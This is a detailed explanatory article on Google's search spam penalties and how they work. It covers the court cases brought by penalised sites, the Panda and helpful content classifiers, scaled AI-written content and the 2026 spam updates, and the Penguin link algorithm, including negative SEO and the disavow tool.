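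Outsiders found both famous cases. Search Engine Roundtable's *BMW's German Site Delisted for "Poor Man" Cloaking* (2006) reports that the blogger Philipp Lenssen had written about BMW's pages before Google removed the site. A newspaper brought Google the evidence on Penney. The Week's *J.C. Penney's 'tawdry' search scam* quotes Matt Rosoff of Business Insider, who thought "tens of thousands" of sites were doing the same. Rosoff was guessing, but if he was even roughly right, the main difference between Penney and those sites was that a reporter had noticed Penney.

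Two famous cases are weak evidence of how Google's millions of other penalties began, though, because the public hears mainly about penalties that journalists cover. Reports from the public can't directly account for most penalties either, since Google received nearly 230,000 reports in 2019, about a twentieth of the number of messages it sent about manual actions. Most penalties probably start with Google's own search for spam, out of public view.

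Fame seems to both hurt and help a site that breaks the rules. It attracts reporters, and Google then has to act quickly and in public. But it also gives Google a reason to readmit the site sooner, even if its reviewers apply the same rules to everyone. People who search for BMW expect to find BMW, and a search engine that leaves it out looks broken, while hardly anyone would miss an obscure shop. Google has not published how long penalties last for large and small sites, so outsiders can't tell how often famous sites are readmitted sooner.

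Cutts told Segal that he wished Google had caught Penney sooner, but thought Google did very well for a company handling a billion searches a day. He also denied that Google had gone easy on Penney because the retailer bought a lot of advertising. Google has since said that, by its own measurement, more than 99% of visits from its results are free of spam. That figure measures what searchers experience, so a system could achieve it while treating two offenders very differently.

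### Penalised owners in court

Site owners who thought a penalty unfair have sued, with little success. Search King ran a network that sold advertising links on sites with high PageRank. In 2002 Google lowered the PageRank of Search King's own sites, and the company sued for interference with its contracts. Google restored the PageRank that November, but Search King continued the lawsuit "as a matter of principle", according to Pinsent Masons' *Google wins search rankings case*.

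In January 2003 a federal court in Oklahoma refused to order Google to restore the rankings. According to Samson's summary in *Search King, Inc. v. Google Technology, Inc*, the court reasoned that a PageRank was an opinion about a site's significance, which the First Amendment protected unless it was provably false. Google admitted that it had deliberately set the score lower than its normal algorithm would have, but this made no difference. The court added that Google had no duty to rank any site. It dismissed the case in May, calling the rankings "constitutionally protected opinions", as quoted in *First Amendment Protection for Search Engine Search Results*, a paper that takes Google's side.

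Search King's lawyer objected that Google had patented PageRank and presented it as objective, and asked how anyone could "invent" an opinion. Princeton CITP's *No Injunction for SearchKing* (2003) reproduces the argument and observes that page rankings don't necessarily reflect any person's judgement. The objection is stronger against ordinary rankings than against Search King's, because somebody at Google had decided that Search King deserved a lower score, and that decision is much closer to an opinion than the output of a formula is.

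But at the time, Google was promising the public "no human involvement or manipulation of results" on its website. The page is quoted in the court papers in *KinderStart v. Google*, a similar suit that another court dismissed in 2007. Google's own chart shows manual actions from August 2004 onwards.

The search marketing publisher e-ventures Worldwide got further with its lawsuit against Google. In September 2014, Google notified the company that 231 of its 232 registered sites were "pure spam" and removed them. e-ventures Worldwide's *Verified Complaint* (2014) says that the company changed its sites and appealed several times without success, and that Google removed its new sites too. According to the complaint, the label was too vague to act on. The company also accused Google of suppressing a business that helped companies get traffic without buying Google's ads.

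Google compared itself to a newspaper that declines to run an article, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Federal Lawsuit Alleging Google Improperly Censored Search Results Clears Hurdle* (2016). But in May 2016 Judge John Steele let e-ventures' lawsuit against Google continue. He reasoned that the order of search results might be opinion, but whether e-ventures had broken Google's published rules was a matter of fact. He also held that editorial freedom would not cover a removal made for anti-competitive reasons. Techdirt's *Court Says Google Doesn't Have A First Amendment Right To Drop A* (2016) objected that any penalised site could now get into court simply by alleging a bad motive.

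The evidence described in *e-ventures Worldwide, LLC v. Google, Inc.* (U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, 2017) shows one manual action in unusual detail. Brandon Falls, a Google analyst, began investigating e-ventures in August 2014 after finding that one of its sites sent people to a malicious spam network. By Google's account, Falls examined more than 350 related sites. At first Google only demoted some of them. In September an anonymous tipster sent Google e-ventures' customer list, and Google decided the same day to remove them all from its search results.

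The timing looked bad for Google, but the sites' content also made e-ventures look bad. Its own consultant had called the sites "way out of bounds", and e-ventures admitted that one held 18,000 articles and 46,000 press releases copied from elsewhere. By mid-November, about two weeks after e-ventures sued, Google had restored 50 sites, and e-ventures abandoned nearly 100 others.

In February 2017 Judge Paul Magnuson ruled for Google on First Amendment grounds. He compared Google's decisions about which sites to remove to a newspaper editor's decisions about what to print, which the Constitution protects "whether they are fair or unfair". The accusation of spam was also true. Google had another defence under section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a federal law that protects companies that remove objectionable material in good faith, but Magnuson found too much doubt about Google's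 good faith to accept that defence without a trial. Goldman, in *First Amendment Protects Google’s De-Indexing of “Pure Spam” Websites*, thought the result inevitable but disagreed with the court's reading of section 230. Goldman argued that accepting the section 230 defence at the start would have ended the case more than a year earlier and wasted much less money.

These were trial court decisions, which other courts need not follow, but they left penalised site owners in the United States with few legal arguments. An owner might still have a claim if Google publicly said something provably false about a site, but Google normally sends its accusations privately. An owner who proved a bad motive could defeat the section 230 defence and still lose under the First Amendment. Most owners can therefore only file a reconsideration request, which Google decides. European regulators have had more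 influence, and since August 30, 2026, manual actions under one policy have had a different effect for people searching in the European Economic Area, according to Google's *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026).

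## Low-quality content at scale: from content farms to machine-written pages

J.C. Penney had broken a published rule, so a reviewer could look at the evidence and penalise it. Two weeks later, Google acted against content farms, companies that published huge numbers of cheap articles to match popular searches. Most of them hadn't broken any rule. They showed the same text to readers and search engines and didn't need paid links to rank, but their articles weren't much use. To demote them, Google had to measure quality directly, and its attempts since 2011 have pushed down many poor sites and some good ones.

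### Articles for fifty cents

Content farms chose search queries first, then produced articles to match them. Wired described the method in a 2009 profile of Demand Media, which owned the how-to site eHow. The company's software looked for phrases that people often searched for, that advertisers would pay to appear beside, and that few existing pages answered. Freelancers then wrote the articles. Demand Media expected to be publishing a million items a month by the following summer.

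Content farms only made sense if writing was very cheap. According to U.S. Department of Justice notes of the February 2025 call, HJ Kim recalled that farms paid students 50 cents an article and published thousands of articles on each topic. Other accounts put the pay at a few dollars or more. If a page earned half a cent in advertising per visit, a 50-cent article would pay for itself after 100 visits, or about two a week for a year. Readers didn't have to like the article, and a disappointed reader who clicked on an ad to find a better answer was worth more than a satisfied one. Search Engine Land reported that Suite101, a large network of freelance writers, told new members in 2009 to write so that "the ads, not your words, satisfy the reader's need".

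The existing signals favoured the farms. An article written to match a query naturally contained the right words, without the repetition of keyword stuffing. Large sites full of useless content also got past a signal called Anchor, which judged a document's quality partly by how many other documents linked to it, according to the U.S. Department of Justice notes of Pandu Nayak's call. Engineers had to develop new signals to promote better pages.

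Kim said he had started Google's page quality team 17 years earlier, around 2008, when content farms were becoming a serious problem. The team's job was to work out which source on a topic was authoritative. Google's measure of page quality, Q* (pronounced "Q star"), is still "hugely important", according to the notes of Kim's call. It depends mostly on the site rather than the query, so a site's score is much the same in every search. But for a narrow technical question, Google may use the query to favour a more technical site over a good general one.

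A score for the whole site suits this problem. A content farm can publish a new article every few seconds, and a search engine can use the site's record to judge each article before it has any links or clicks.

### How Panda turned opinions into a score

Google released its best-known ranking change against content farms on February 24, 2011, and later named it Panda after the engineer Navneet Panda. Neither set of Justice Department notes mentions Panda, so its exact relation to Q* is unclear, but Panda's general method is public.

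Amit Singhal, then Google's head of search ranking, and Matt Cutts told Wired in March 2011 that the company had begun by sending pages to outside testers with a list of questions. These included whether the testers would give the site their credit card details, or give their child medicine that it recommended. That May, Google's *More guidance on building high-quality sites* (2011) listed 23 questions of this kind. Some concern trust, such as whether an expert wrote the article. Others nearly describe a content farm, such as whether a site picks topics by guessing what will rank well, or has several overlapping articles with slightly different keywords.

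People could answer these questions for a few thousand sites at most. To cover the rest, engineers built a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples how to sort new ones. Cutts described it as putting sites like Wikipedia and The New York Times on one side and low-quality sites on the other.

A patent that Google filed in March 2008, around the time Kim's team began, sets out a very similar procedure. *Might Quality Ratings Influence Web Page Rankings?* summarises it and warns that it doesn't explain exactly how Panda works. People rate the pages of a sample of sites from 1 to 5, and the system combines the ratings into one figure per site. It also records things a computer can measure, such as how much of the text is copied, how good the grammar is and how many pages are blank. It then looks for the relationship between the measurements and the ratings. In the simplest version,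 this would be a regression:

$$\hat{y} = w_0 + w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots$$

Here each $x$ is a measurement of the site and $\hat{y}$ is the predicted rating. The computer chooses the weights $w$ that bring the predictions as close as possible to what people actually said about the sample. It can then score a site that nobody has rated. Cortes and Riley (2015), in *Prediction of human ratings or rankings of information retrieval quality*, patented the same idea for individual documents, and Kim said that Google fits most of its signals by some form of regression. (A third patent, with Navneet Panda as an inventor, uses counts of links and searches to adjust the scores of whole groups of pages. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google's Navneet Panda Gets A Published Patent* thought it probably wasn't the Panda update.)

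The classifier's output is based on features that tended to go with trust in the sample, rather than on trust itself, and a content farm can improve many of those features without hiring anyone who knows the subject. That is why Google published its questions but kept the measurements secret.

Google warned site owners that, under Panda, poor content on one part of a site could lower the rankings of the whole site, and that removing or merging weak pages might help the good ones. Suppose a site's score were the average of its pages' scores. A site with 200 pages that deserve a 4 and 800 that deserve a 2 would score 2.4. If the owner deleted 600 of the weak pages, the score would rise to 3.0 without any article being improved. Google hasn't said how it actually combined the pages, but its warning gave owners good reason to delete weak ones.

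### What Panda hit

Panda's first release, which covered only the United States, noticeably changed the results of 11.8% of queries, according to Google's *Finding more high-quality sites in search* (2011). In April, Google (2011) extended Panda to everyone searching in English and added new signals that affected about 2% of US queries. The August extension to most other languages affected 6–9% of queries, according to Google's *High-quality sites algorithm launched in additional languages* (2011).

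Google had one outside check on Panda's first release. A week earlier, it had launched a Chrome extension that let people block sites from their own search results. Panda didn't use this data, but it "addressed" 84% of the several dozen most-blocked domains. That is decent evidence that the classifier found sites people disliked, but it doesn't show how many sites Panda demoted that people liked. In April, Google began using the blocking data in the algorithm in some "high-confidence situations", which made any later agreement between Panda and the blocking data less informative.

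Sistrix, a German company that tracks search results, measured the damage by comparing rankings for a million keywords before and after. It gave each site a visibility score based on its positions and the clicks they would probably bring. According to Search Engine Land's *Number Crunchers*, Suite101 lost 94% of its visibility, Associated Content 93%, EzineArticles 90% and HubPages 87%. All four sites published articles from many outside contributors.

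But the visibility score of eHow, probably the best-known content farm, rose from 270 to 310. Weintraub (2011), in *Who got knocked in Google's algorithm update?*, pointed out that eHow's owner might profit from the fall of its competitors. When Panda reached Britain in April, however, Sistrix found that eHow's British site lost 84% of its visibility. Google said the April version reached further into the "long tail" of low-quality sites, which it hadn't been able to assess before, but eHow was already well known. Its case suggests that the first classifier had learned the surface features of some content farms rather than what made them low-quality.

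A site-wide score also didn't move all of a site's pages in the same direction. Luke Beatty, who ran Associated Content for Yahoo, told the Columbia Journalism Review that about a third of its articles had risen and two-thirds had fallen. Panda was one of hundreds of ranking factors, and an article could rise if the pages above it fell further. Mahalo, another content farm, laid off staff immediately.

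The list of losers included sites that are hard to describe as content farms. SpringerLink, run by the scientific publisher Springer, lost 49% of its counted ranking positions, and cnx.org, a library of free textbooks, lost 80%. Sistrix measured rankings rather than quality, and its numbers could be wrong for a given site. The technology blog Ubergizmo, listed with a 73% loss, responded with a chart showing that its search traffic had risen. Panda clearly demoted some good sites, but nobody outside Google can say how many.

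The Indian technology blog Digital Inspiration lost 85% of its positions. In *Site Traffic Improves Two Weeks After Google's Panda Update*, its owner describes filing a reconsideration request, then realising that it probably couldn't work because there was no manual action to lift. Traffic began to recover after two weeks. Google collected complaints on its webmaster forum and passed them to the search quality team as feedback for the engineers, but site owners had no right to an answer.

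The discussion site MetaFilter waited much longer. Its traffic from Google dropped suddenly in November 2012, and Google wouldn't discuss it. Cutts confirmed in June 2014 that a change to the algorithm was responsible, according to On the Media's *Algorithm* (2014). A site owner in this position first has to guess which change caused the drop. Search Engine Land's *On MetaFilter Being Penalized By Google* explains that two updates came out in the same week of 2014, one against thin content and one against outright spam, and each called for a different repair. Owners who guessed correctly might still have to wait for Google to run Panda again. Google ran it roughly monthly at first, but one gap between runs, from 2014 to 2015, lasted almost ten months.

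Panda also cost Google revenue, because many farms carried advertisements that Google sold for a share of the money. Cutts said in 2016 that the loss through some partners was large enough for Google to disclose it on an earnings call. It is therefore hard to see Panda as a way to help Google's own advertising business, at least in the short term. YouTube, which Google owns, was among the sites that gained, and Google called that "happenstance".

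Panda nearly put several of the original farms out of business. Suite101 announced that it would stop publishing articles altogether, after its writers had kept producing them mainly for the revenue despite an earlier change of direction. By January 2016 Google was describing Panda as part of its core ranking system.

### The helpful content system

In August 2022 Google introduced a second site-wide classifier, the helpful content system. It was meant to catch pages written "for search engines first", a somewhat different target from Panda's. In accompanying guidance, Google asked site owners whether they were writing to a word count because they had heard that Google preferred one, or promising to answer a question that had no answer, such as when an unscheduled film would be released.

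As before, a machine-learning model estimated how much of a site was unhelpful, and a site with a lot of unhelpful content ranked lower even for its useful pages. Google said this was neither a manual action nor a spam penalty. The system ran continuously, but a site that removed its unhelpful pages might still rank lower for months, until the system determined that the removal was lasting. The delay made sense against spammers, who could otherwise delete such pages and restore them a week later. But an honest publisher could go months with little income and no way of knowing whether the system's assessment had been right.

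The first version of the helpful content system had little effect that outsiders could see. The September 2023 update had a much larger one, and many small publishers said it had ruined them. The best known was HouseFresh, which buys and tests air purifiers. In February 2024 it published a long article accusing large magazine publishers of ranking above it with recommendations for products they hadn't properly tested. HouseFresh told the BBC that by May Google was sending it about 200 visitors a day, down from around 4,000 the previous October. Google had made several other changes in those months, so the helpful content system may not have caused all of that loss. The complaints also give a one-sided picture of the update, because small sites that gained visitors had little reason to write about it.

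Still, the complaint is plausible given how such a classifier works. A small review site and a spam site that imitates one can share most of their measurable features: product names in the titles, comparison tables, links that earn a commission. Testing an air purifier for a month leaves few traces that a program can check. A famous magazine, on the other hand, has a long record of links and searches for its name, and its shopping pages benefit from that record. (Google later dealt with one form of this under a separate policy on third-party content.)

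Google at first told site owners to concentrate on their readers. In March 2024 it merged the helpful content system into its core ranking and said that several signals would replace the single one it had used. In August 2024 it announced a core update, a broad revision of its main ranking systems, that took account of complaints from small and independent sites. Some of these sites recovered part of their traffic, but many didn't. That October Google invited about 20 affected publishers to its headquarters. According to people who attended, staff apologised and said nothing was wrong with their sites, but couldn't promise that the traffic would return.

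If those accounts are right, Google's staff could agree that a demoted site was good and still not fix its ranking. Adjusting 20 sites by hand would have been unfair to thousands of others, and it would have violated the principle of sticking with the algorithm's output. Staff could try to improve the system instead, but merging the classifier into core ranking had removed the only label site owners could use to identify which part of the system to complain about.

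### Product reviews as a test

Most evidence on whether search results improved over this period comes from Google, which measures quality with its own raters. *Is Google Getting Worse?* (Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues, 2024) is one of the few independent attempts to find out. It tracked the results of 7,392 searches for product reviews on Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo from autumn 2022 to autumn 2023. Such searches attract affiliate marketing, in which a site earns a commission when a reader follows its link and buys something. This gives writers a reason to recommend products they have never tried.

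For comparison, the researchers ran the same searches through a plain word-matching engine on a large snapshot of the web. Only a small share of the review pages there used affiliate links, compared with a majority in the commercial engines' results. Pages with more affiliate marketing also tended to have simpler text. All three engines let through large spam campaigns.

Spam sites disappeared from the results after some updates, but the effect was mostly short-lived because others took their place. Google improved somewhat on affiliate spam over the year and did better than its competitors, but the researchers' measures of text quality declined slowly on all three engines. Google responded that product reviews were a small part of search and pointed to its improvement.

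Google was right that the study covered only a narrow slice of searches. The study also measured features of the text rather than whether readers got good advice, and an affiliate link doesn't make a review dishonest (HouseFresh uses them). DuckDuckGo takes many of its results from Bing, so the findings for the three engines aren't independent. The finding about updates is the most reliable because it compares each engine with itself over time. But the study ended before Google's changes of March 2024 and before machine-written text was as widespread as it is now, so it can't show how good product searches are in 2026.

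### From who wrote it to why

Content farms had to pay somebody, even if only 50 cents. Language models removed most of that cost. They also undermined Google's rule against "automatically generated content", which made sense when automatic text was mostly gibberish. *Explaining Scaled Content Abuse* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in April 2022 John Mueller of Google still told site owners that text from machine-learning tools broke the rule. Ten months later, after the release of ChatGPT, Google said that it allowed appropriate use of AI but not automation aimed mainly at manipulating rankings.

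Rijo describes a case from late 2023 that shows how little effort the new method took. The marketer Jake Ward announced an "SEO heist" on behalf of a startup called Causal. He had taken the list of pages from Exceljet, a site of spreadsheet tutorials, and used AI to publish about 1,800 articles on the same topics. He claimed 3.6 million visits. By mid-December Causal was getting only about 190,000 visits, down from about 610,000 at the start of October. Google's rules already prohibited automation aimed mainly at manipulating rankings, but it isn't clear how much of the fall came from an automatic demotion and how much from Ward's public boasting.

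In March 2024 Google replaced its rule about automation with one against "scaled content abuse". Google's spam policies define this as generating many pages mainly to manipulate rankings and not to help users, and they prohibit such content "no matter how it's created", whether by people or by a language model. Their examples include rewriting other sites' text with synonyms, stitching together pieces of several pages, and splitting the output across many sites to hide its scale.

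Judging pages by their purpose rather than their authorship saved Google from having to prove who wrote them, which was becoming impossible once a person had lightly edited the machine's draft. It also left honest uses of AI alone. But purpose is harder to observe than authorship. Google publishes no page count or publishing rate that would trigger the policy, and high volume alone is not a violation. To tell a publisher with 10,000 useful pages from a spammer with 10,000 useless ones, Google has to judge the quality of the pages, which is the same problem it had with Panda. It now instructs its quality raters to look at several pages of a site and give the lowest score if the site is full of such material, even when they can't tell how the owner produced it. SpamBrain, Google's machine-learning spam detector, and human reviewers enforce the policy.

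Google also puts financial pressure on spam sites, in addition to lowering their rankings. Rijo notes that Google doesn't allow ads it serves on pages that violate its spam policies. Since December 2024, it has also rejected ads that lead to sites removed from Search by a manual action. A content farm that relies on advertising can therefore lose both its visitors and its income if Google catches it.

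When Google announced the policy, it forecast a 40% reduction in low-quality, unoriginal content in its results. In April 2024 it reported a 45% reduction. Both figures cover that spring's ranking changes and earlier work going back to 2022, so the new policy accounts for only part of them. Google didn't publish the sample or explain how it decided that a page was unoriginal. The figures may well be right by Google's own measure, but they don't count the good pages that disappeared along with the bad ones. According to Kim in February 2025, people still complained about quality, and AI was making it worse.

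### The August 2026 spam update

Google has kept releasing spam updates, four of them between March and September 2026. The third ran for about 64 hours, from August 18 to August 21, and covered every language, according to Google's *August 2026 spam update* (2026). Google didn't say what kind of spam the update targeted. Search Engine Journal (2026) noted that Google hadn't said whether it targeted pages written to sway AI answers.

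The evidence about the update comes from people who studied the sites that lost rankings. Montti (2026), in *Reports Indicate Google's Spam Update Focused On SEO AI Content*, collected reports that the update had caught mass-produced AI text. GSQi's *Google's August 2026 Spam Update* (2026) describes four unnamed sites in more detail. "Programmatic" pages are pages that software creates by filling a template from a database.

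| Site | What GSQi found | Searches affected |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive topic, many countries | programmatic pages padded with AI text | more than 200,000 lost |
| Amazon affiliate shop | product lists copied from Amazon, AI text below them | more than 14,000 lost |
| Product information | 1.5 million pages, about 85% of them programmatic | not given |
| Very risky niche | 250,000 pages that redirect visitors to a worse site | nearly 25,000 lost or lower |

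The third site also had sections where real people contributed, and these fell too, just as the good pages on a mixed site did under Panda. GSQi thought most of the site added nothing and didn't regard its demotion as a mistake, but it affected the contributors just as a mistaken demotion would have.

GSQi, a consultancy that helps sites recover from such updates, found these cases by looking for big drops or hearing from the owners. It had no comparison group of similar sites that weren't hit. It also relied on software to detect AI text, which can be wrong, although whether AI wrote the text shouldn't matter under the current policy. So the four cases show what kind of site the update hit, but not how many similar sites it missed.

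*Google August 2026 Spam Update Explained* (2026), by the marketing agency Be Found Online, reports broader data from the ranking tracker SE Ranking. Of the pages in the top ten before the update, 16.71% had dropped out of the top 100 for the same search afterwards, compared with 9.2% in a similar period without a confirmed update. The update therefore seems to have removed about 7 or 8 in every hundred of these pages, and more than half of the disappearances might have happened without it. A publisher whose pages dropped out of the results that week couldn't safely conclude that Google had judged the site to be spam.

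GSQi says that sites can recover, usually after months without spamming. Google began its next spam update sooner than that, on September 24. Schwartz (2026), in *Google September 2026 Spam Update Is Rolling Out*, expected it to affect only sites that spam, but added that any update may cause collateral damage.

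## Paid links and the Penguin update: punishing links or ignoring them

In April 2012 Google released Penguin, an algorithm update that it used to judge a site largely by links on other people's pages, whereas its content updates had looked at pages that the site's owner had published. Google aimed Penguin at sites that had bought or manufactured links, as somebody had done for J.C. Penney. Until 2016 Penguin demoted the sites it caught below where they would otherwise have ranked. Since then it has mostly ignored bad links and left the rest of the site's ranking alone. Both policies remove the ranking boost that the buyer paid for, but demotion can also hurt a site whose owner did nothing wrong, because anyone can link to any site.

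### What Penguin looked for

Google (2012) said the update would lower the rankings of sites that broke its existing rules, and named keyword stuffing and link schemes as typical offences. One example was a page of "spun" text, which software had reworded until it made no sense, with links unrelated to the words around them. Matt Cutts, who signed the announcement, admitted that most affected sites were less blatant and that recognising them as spam might take expertise. He didn't disclose the signals the update used.

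Penguin noticeably changed the results for about 3.1% of English queries, a much smaller share than Panda's first release did. The share was about 3% in German, Chinese and Arabic, and 5% in Polish, which had more spam.

People who worked on affected sites supplied some of the missing details. According to Search Engine Journal's *A Complete Guide To the Google Penguin Algorithm Update*, Penguin weighed a site's spammy incoming links against its good ones, so a site with many good links could survive some bad ones. The first version checked only links to a site's home page and main category pages, and a version released in May 2013 checked links to pages deeper in the site. Some demotions affected a site only for the search phrases it had promoted most heavily, while others affected the whole site. A demotion could follow a site to a new web address if the owner redirected visitors from the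 old one.

### Why Google demoted whole sites

The consultant Marie Haynes describes the early Penguin as having two parts, one that discounted bad links and one that demoted the site. Google doesn't seem to have explained publicly why it needed the second part. The closest explanation is a remark about Panda by Google's Gary Illyes, who said that Google demotes a site when it works out that the site "is trying to game our systems, and unfortunately, successfully" (quoted in Search Engine Land's *Google Panda demotes or adjusts your rankings down*).

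The word "successfully" suggests one good reason. Suppose a shop buys 1,000 links and Google recognises 300 of them. If Google ignores those 300, the other 700 still lift the shop's rank. A demotion can cancel the effect of the links Google missed too. It also puts the shop's rank at risk, whereas a shop whose links are merely ignored loses only the money it paid for them.

Google may also have lacked a precise enough way to ignore spam links instead of punishing sites for them. Schwartz's *Google Penguin doesn’t penalize for bad links* quotes Illyes as saying, when Penguin changed in 2016, that the team had "managed to devalue spam instead of demoting". *Penguin Questions & Concerns Cleared Up*, which Search Engine Journal published after interviewing Illyes, described the new version as achieving something that web spam algorithms had never managed before. Both descriptions suggest that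 Google could not have made the change four years earlier.

### Attacks with bad links

Spam comments marked nofollow couldn't hurt the site they linked to. After Penguin, other bad links could get a site demoted, so a competitor could buy bad links to it, a tactic known as negative SEO.

Google once told site owners in its help pages that there was "almost nothing a competitor can do" to harm their ranking. It later changed this to say that it "works hard to prevent" such harm. Schwartz, in *Google's New Stance On Negative SEO*, dates the change to around March 14, 2012, more than a month before Penguin, so it isn't evidence that Penguin made attacks easier.

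The best-known test comes from TastyPlacement, an Austin search agency that attacked one of its own sites with paid links and published the results in June 2012 as an *Infographic*. The site advertised pool cleaning in Houston and ranked third for "pool cleaning houston". The agency bought 45,000 links in blog comments for $15 and 7,000 in forum profiles for $5. A week later the site had risen to second. The agency then paid $20 for links in the sidebars of four spam blogs, and by the next day the site was off the first page. Its ranking also fell noticeably for 26 of the 51 other phrases the agency tracked. A few days after publication, the site was back to 16th for its main phrase.

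The agency concluded that anyone could now destroy a small business's livelihood for very little money. One weak site, with no comparison site, is little evidence for such a broad claim. Penguin also probably did not cause the fall. Google updated Penguin's list of affected sites only on April 24 and May 25 that spring, so unless the blog links went up just before the second date, some other part of Google's ranking must have reacted to them.

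The timing fits better in a complaint by Paul Mather, who managed a site whose owner refused to build links. Mather wrote that someone had pointed 1,000 spam links at four of the site's pages, and that its traffic fell from 80,000 visitors a day to 40,000 when Penguin came out. Nobody checked this account, and Search Engine Journal notes that many owners blame an attack when Google catches them with bad links of their own.

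Other attempts failed. In April 2012 Rand Fishkin, who ran the SEO company SEOmoz, invited attackers to try to hurt its site. By late July the site had received a warning about unnatural links, but Search Engine Roundtable's *Did Negative SEO Beat SEOmoz?* (2012) found no sign that it had lost rank. Fishkin later conceded on SparkToro's blog that the challenge had been so public that Google might have protected the site by hand. SEOmoz also had far more good links than a pool cleaner in Houston. In 2018, after Google had changed Penguin, an SEO veteran spent ten weeks pointing links from spam domains at an old site. The veteran saw no harm, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Were You Able To Hurt A Web Sites Ranking With Spammy Links?* (2018), but the site had little rank to lose.

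Cutts said in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google's Matt Cutts* (2013) that such attacks were possible but very rare. Google could see far more cases than anyone else, though it had an obvious interest in reassuring people. Cheap attacks probably worked on some small sites in 2012, but Fishkin, who believes they are possible, was still looking for an indisputable public example. People keep trying, and *Extending the BEND Framework to Webgraphs* (2025) lists paying for "toxic" links to a competitor among the common tactics.

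### Cleaning up other people's links

After Penguin demoted a site, its owner needed to get links removed from strangers' sites. Some strangers ignored emails and others asked for money. TastyPlacement met the owner of the four spam blogs in its test when he charged it a fee to remove links to one of its clients. He then charged a similar fee to put up the test links.

On October 16, 2012 Google gave site owners another option, a tool for disavowing links. Google's *A new tool to disavow links* (2012) explained that an owner could upload a plain text file of links for Google to ignore, with one address on each line, or a line such as "domain:spamdomain1.com" to cover a whole site. Google said the tool was for people with a manual action for unnatural links, and told everyone else that they generally needn't worry about it. The tool's own page addressed a broader group, anyone whose ranking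 was suffering from "low-quality links you do not control", as quoted in The Next Web's *Google’s Disavow Links tool lets site masters ask to exclude low-quality links* (2012). This comes close to admitting that other people's links could harm a site's ranking.

SEO Book's *Google Disavow Tool* asked why Google didn't simply discount the links it already considered bad. Site owners had to guess which links those were, and if they guessed wrong, they could lose the benefit of good links. One reader of Google's announcement feared that nervous owners would badly damage good sites. Another pointed out that spammers could now buy links freely and disavow them if caught, which would weaken the deterrent. A third called it "genius" to get spammers to list the places they had spammed. Google could have used the lists to train its detectors, but the sources here give no evidence that it did.

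One experiment suggests that the disavow tool worked, though slowly. Zyppy's *Disavow* describes how a site owner disavowed all 35,000 links he could find to his site on April 3, 2013. Nothing happened for almost two months, but soon after Google released a new version of Penguin in late May, the site's rankings "dropped like a rock". The new version might have demoted the site anyway, but other SEOs reported similar effects.

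### Waiting for the next run

Zyppy's rankings may have held for so long because Penguin didn't run continuously. Google recalculated the list of affected sites periodically, so a site that had cleaned up its links stayed demoted until the next run. Search Engine Journal shows the traffic of one site that waited 17 months. The dates and shares below come from Google, Search Engine Journal and Search Engine Land's *Google algorithm updates*.

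| Penguin run | Months since the last run | Queries affected |
|---|---|---|
| April 24, 2012 | – | 3.1% |
| May 25, 2012 | 1 | less than 0.1% |
| October 5, 2012 | 4 | not given |
| May 22, 2013 | 8 | 2.3% |
| October 4, 2013 | 4 | about 1% |
| October 17, 2014 | 12 | less than 1% |
| September 23, 2016 | 23 | not given |

The disavow tool came out eleven days after the October 2012 run, so the first owners to use it against a Penguin demotion waited more than seven months to learn whether it had helped. An owner who finished cleaning up in November 2014 would have waited 22 months, longer than many small businesses can go without customers from Google.

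The delay also helped spammers. A site that began buying links in November 2014 couldn't get onto Penguin's list until the next run, nearly two years later. It still risked a manual action, and Google could still discount individual links, but until then it didn't face the Penguin penalty meant to deter link buyers.

### From demoting sites to ignoring links

Google changed Penguin in two ways on September 23, 2016, as Illyes (2016) explained in *Penguin is now part of our core algorithm*. Penguin would update its data continuously, so changes would usually take effect soon after Google revisited a page. It would also devalue spam rather than affect the ranking of the whole site. Both changes were among site owners' top requests.

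According to Search Engine Roundtable, a demoted site might fall ten pages in the results, while a site that only lost credit for its bad links might fall one. But Search Engine Roundtable's *Google's Gary Illyes Hints Sites Rankings Dropped With Penguin 4.0* (2016) reports Illyes as implying that sites that had escaped demotion under the old Penguin lost rank once the new one began to discount their links.

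Google didn't give up punishment altogether. Illyes said that site owners had less need of the disavow tool for Penguin, but that reviewers might still take harsher action against a site that spammed systematically. Google still offers the tool, and a new list of disavowed links can take a few weeks to have an effect, according to Google's *Disavow links to your site*. Search Engine Journal's guide maintains that some automatic link penalties survived 2016, citing first-hand experience of rankings recovering after a disavowal. That is possible, but rankings also recover for other reasons.

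Later updates followed the same approach. Google said its July 2021 link spam update was meant to "nullify" spammy links, and it released another in December 2022. Google now tells owners that a site hit by other kinds of spam update may improve if it follows the rules for some months, but that removing bad links after a link spam update may not help. Once Google stops counting those links, the site can't regain the ranking benefit they gave it.

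When Google ignores bought links, the site that bought them loses only an advantage it shouldn't have had. An honest site is worse off if Google wrongly ignores its genuine links, because the owner has no violation to correct and Google's list of the site's incoming links doesn't show which ones it ignores.

### What each policy deters

A small example with invented numbers shows what Google gave up in 2016 and what it gained. Suppose a shop can buy links for a cost $c$ of $1,000. If Google misses them, the shop earns an extra $G$ = $10,000 over the year. Google catches them with probability $p$ = 0.6, before they have earned anything. If it then ignores them, the shop's expected gain is

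$$(1-p)G - c = 0.4 \times 10{,}000 - 1{,}000 = 3{,}000$$

Buying links is still a good bet, even though Google catches most buyers. Now suppose that Google demotes the shop instead, and that this costs the shop $D$ = $8,000 of the profit it was already making. The expected gain becomes

$$(1-p)G - pD - c = 4{,}000 - 4{,}800 - 1{,}000 = -1{,}800$$

With these numbers, ignoring paid links deters the shop only if Google catches more than 90% of buyers, while demotion deters it once Google catches more than 50%. So demotion is most useful to a search engine that is bad at catching buyers.

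However, it does not deter a spammer who uses a throwaway site. Such a site has no honest profit to lose, so $D$ is zero and the gain is $3,000 under either policy.

Demoting sites for bad links also gives their rivals a reason to attack them. Suppose a rival can spend $100 on bad links that have a 30% chance of getting an honest shop demoted. If demoted, the shop would lose $8,000, and the rival would win $2,000 of its business. The rival can then expect to gain $500 after paying for the links, and the shop can expect to lose $2,400. If Google ignores the links instead, the rival loses its $100. Links that Google fails to notice may even help the shop, as the first batch seemed to help the pool cleaner.

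| Expected result | Links ignored | Site demoted |
|---|---|---|
| Established shop that buys links | +$3,000 | −$1,800 |
| Spammer with a throwaway site | +$3,000 | +$3,000 |
| Rival who attacks an honest shop | −$100 | +$500 |
| Honest shop under attack | $0 | −$2,400 |

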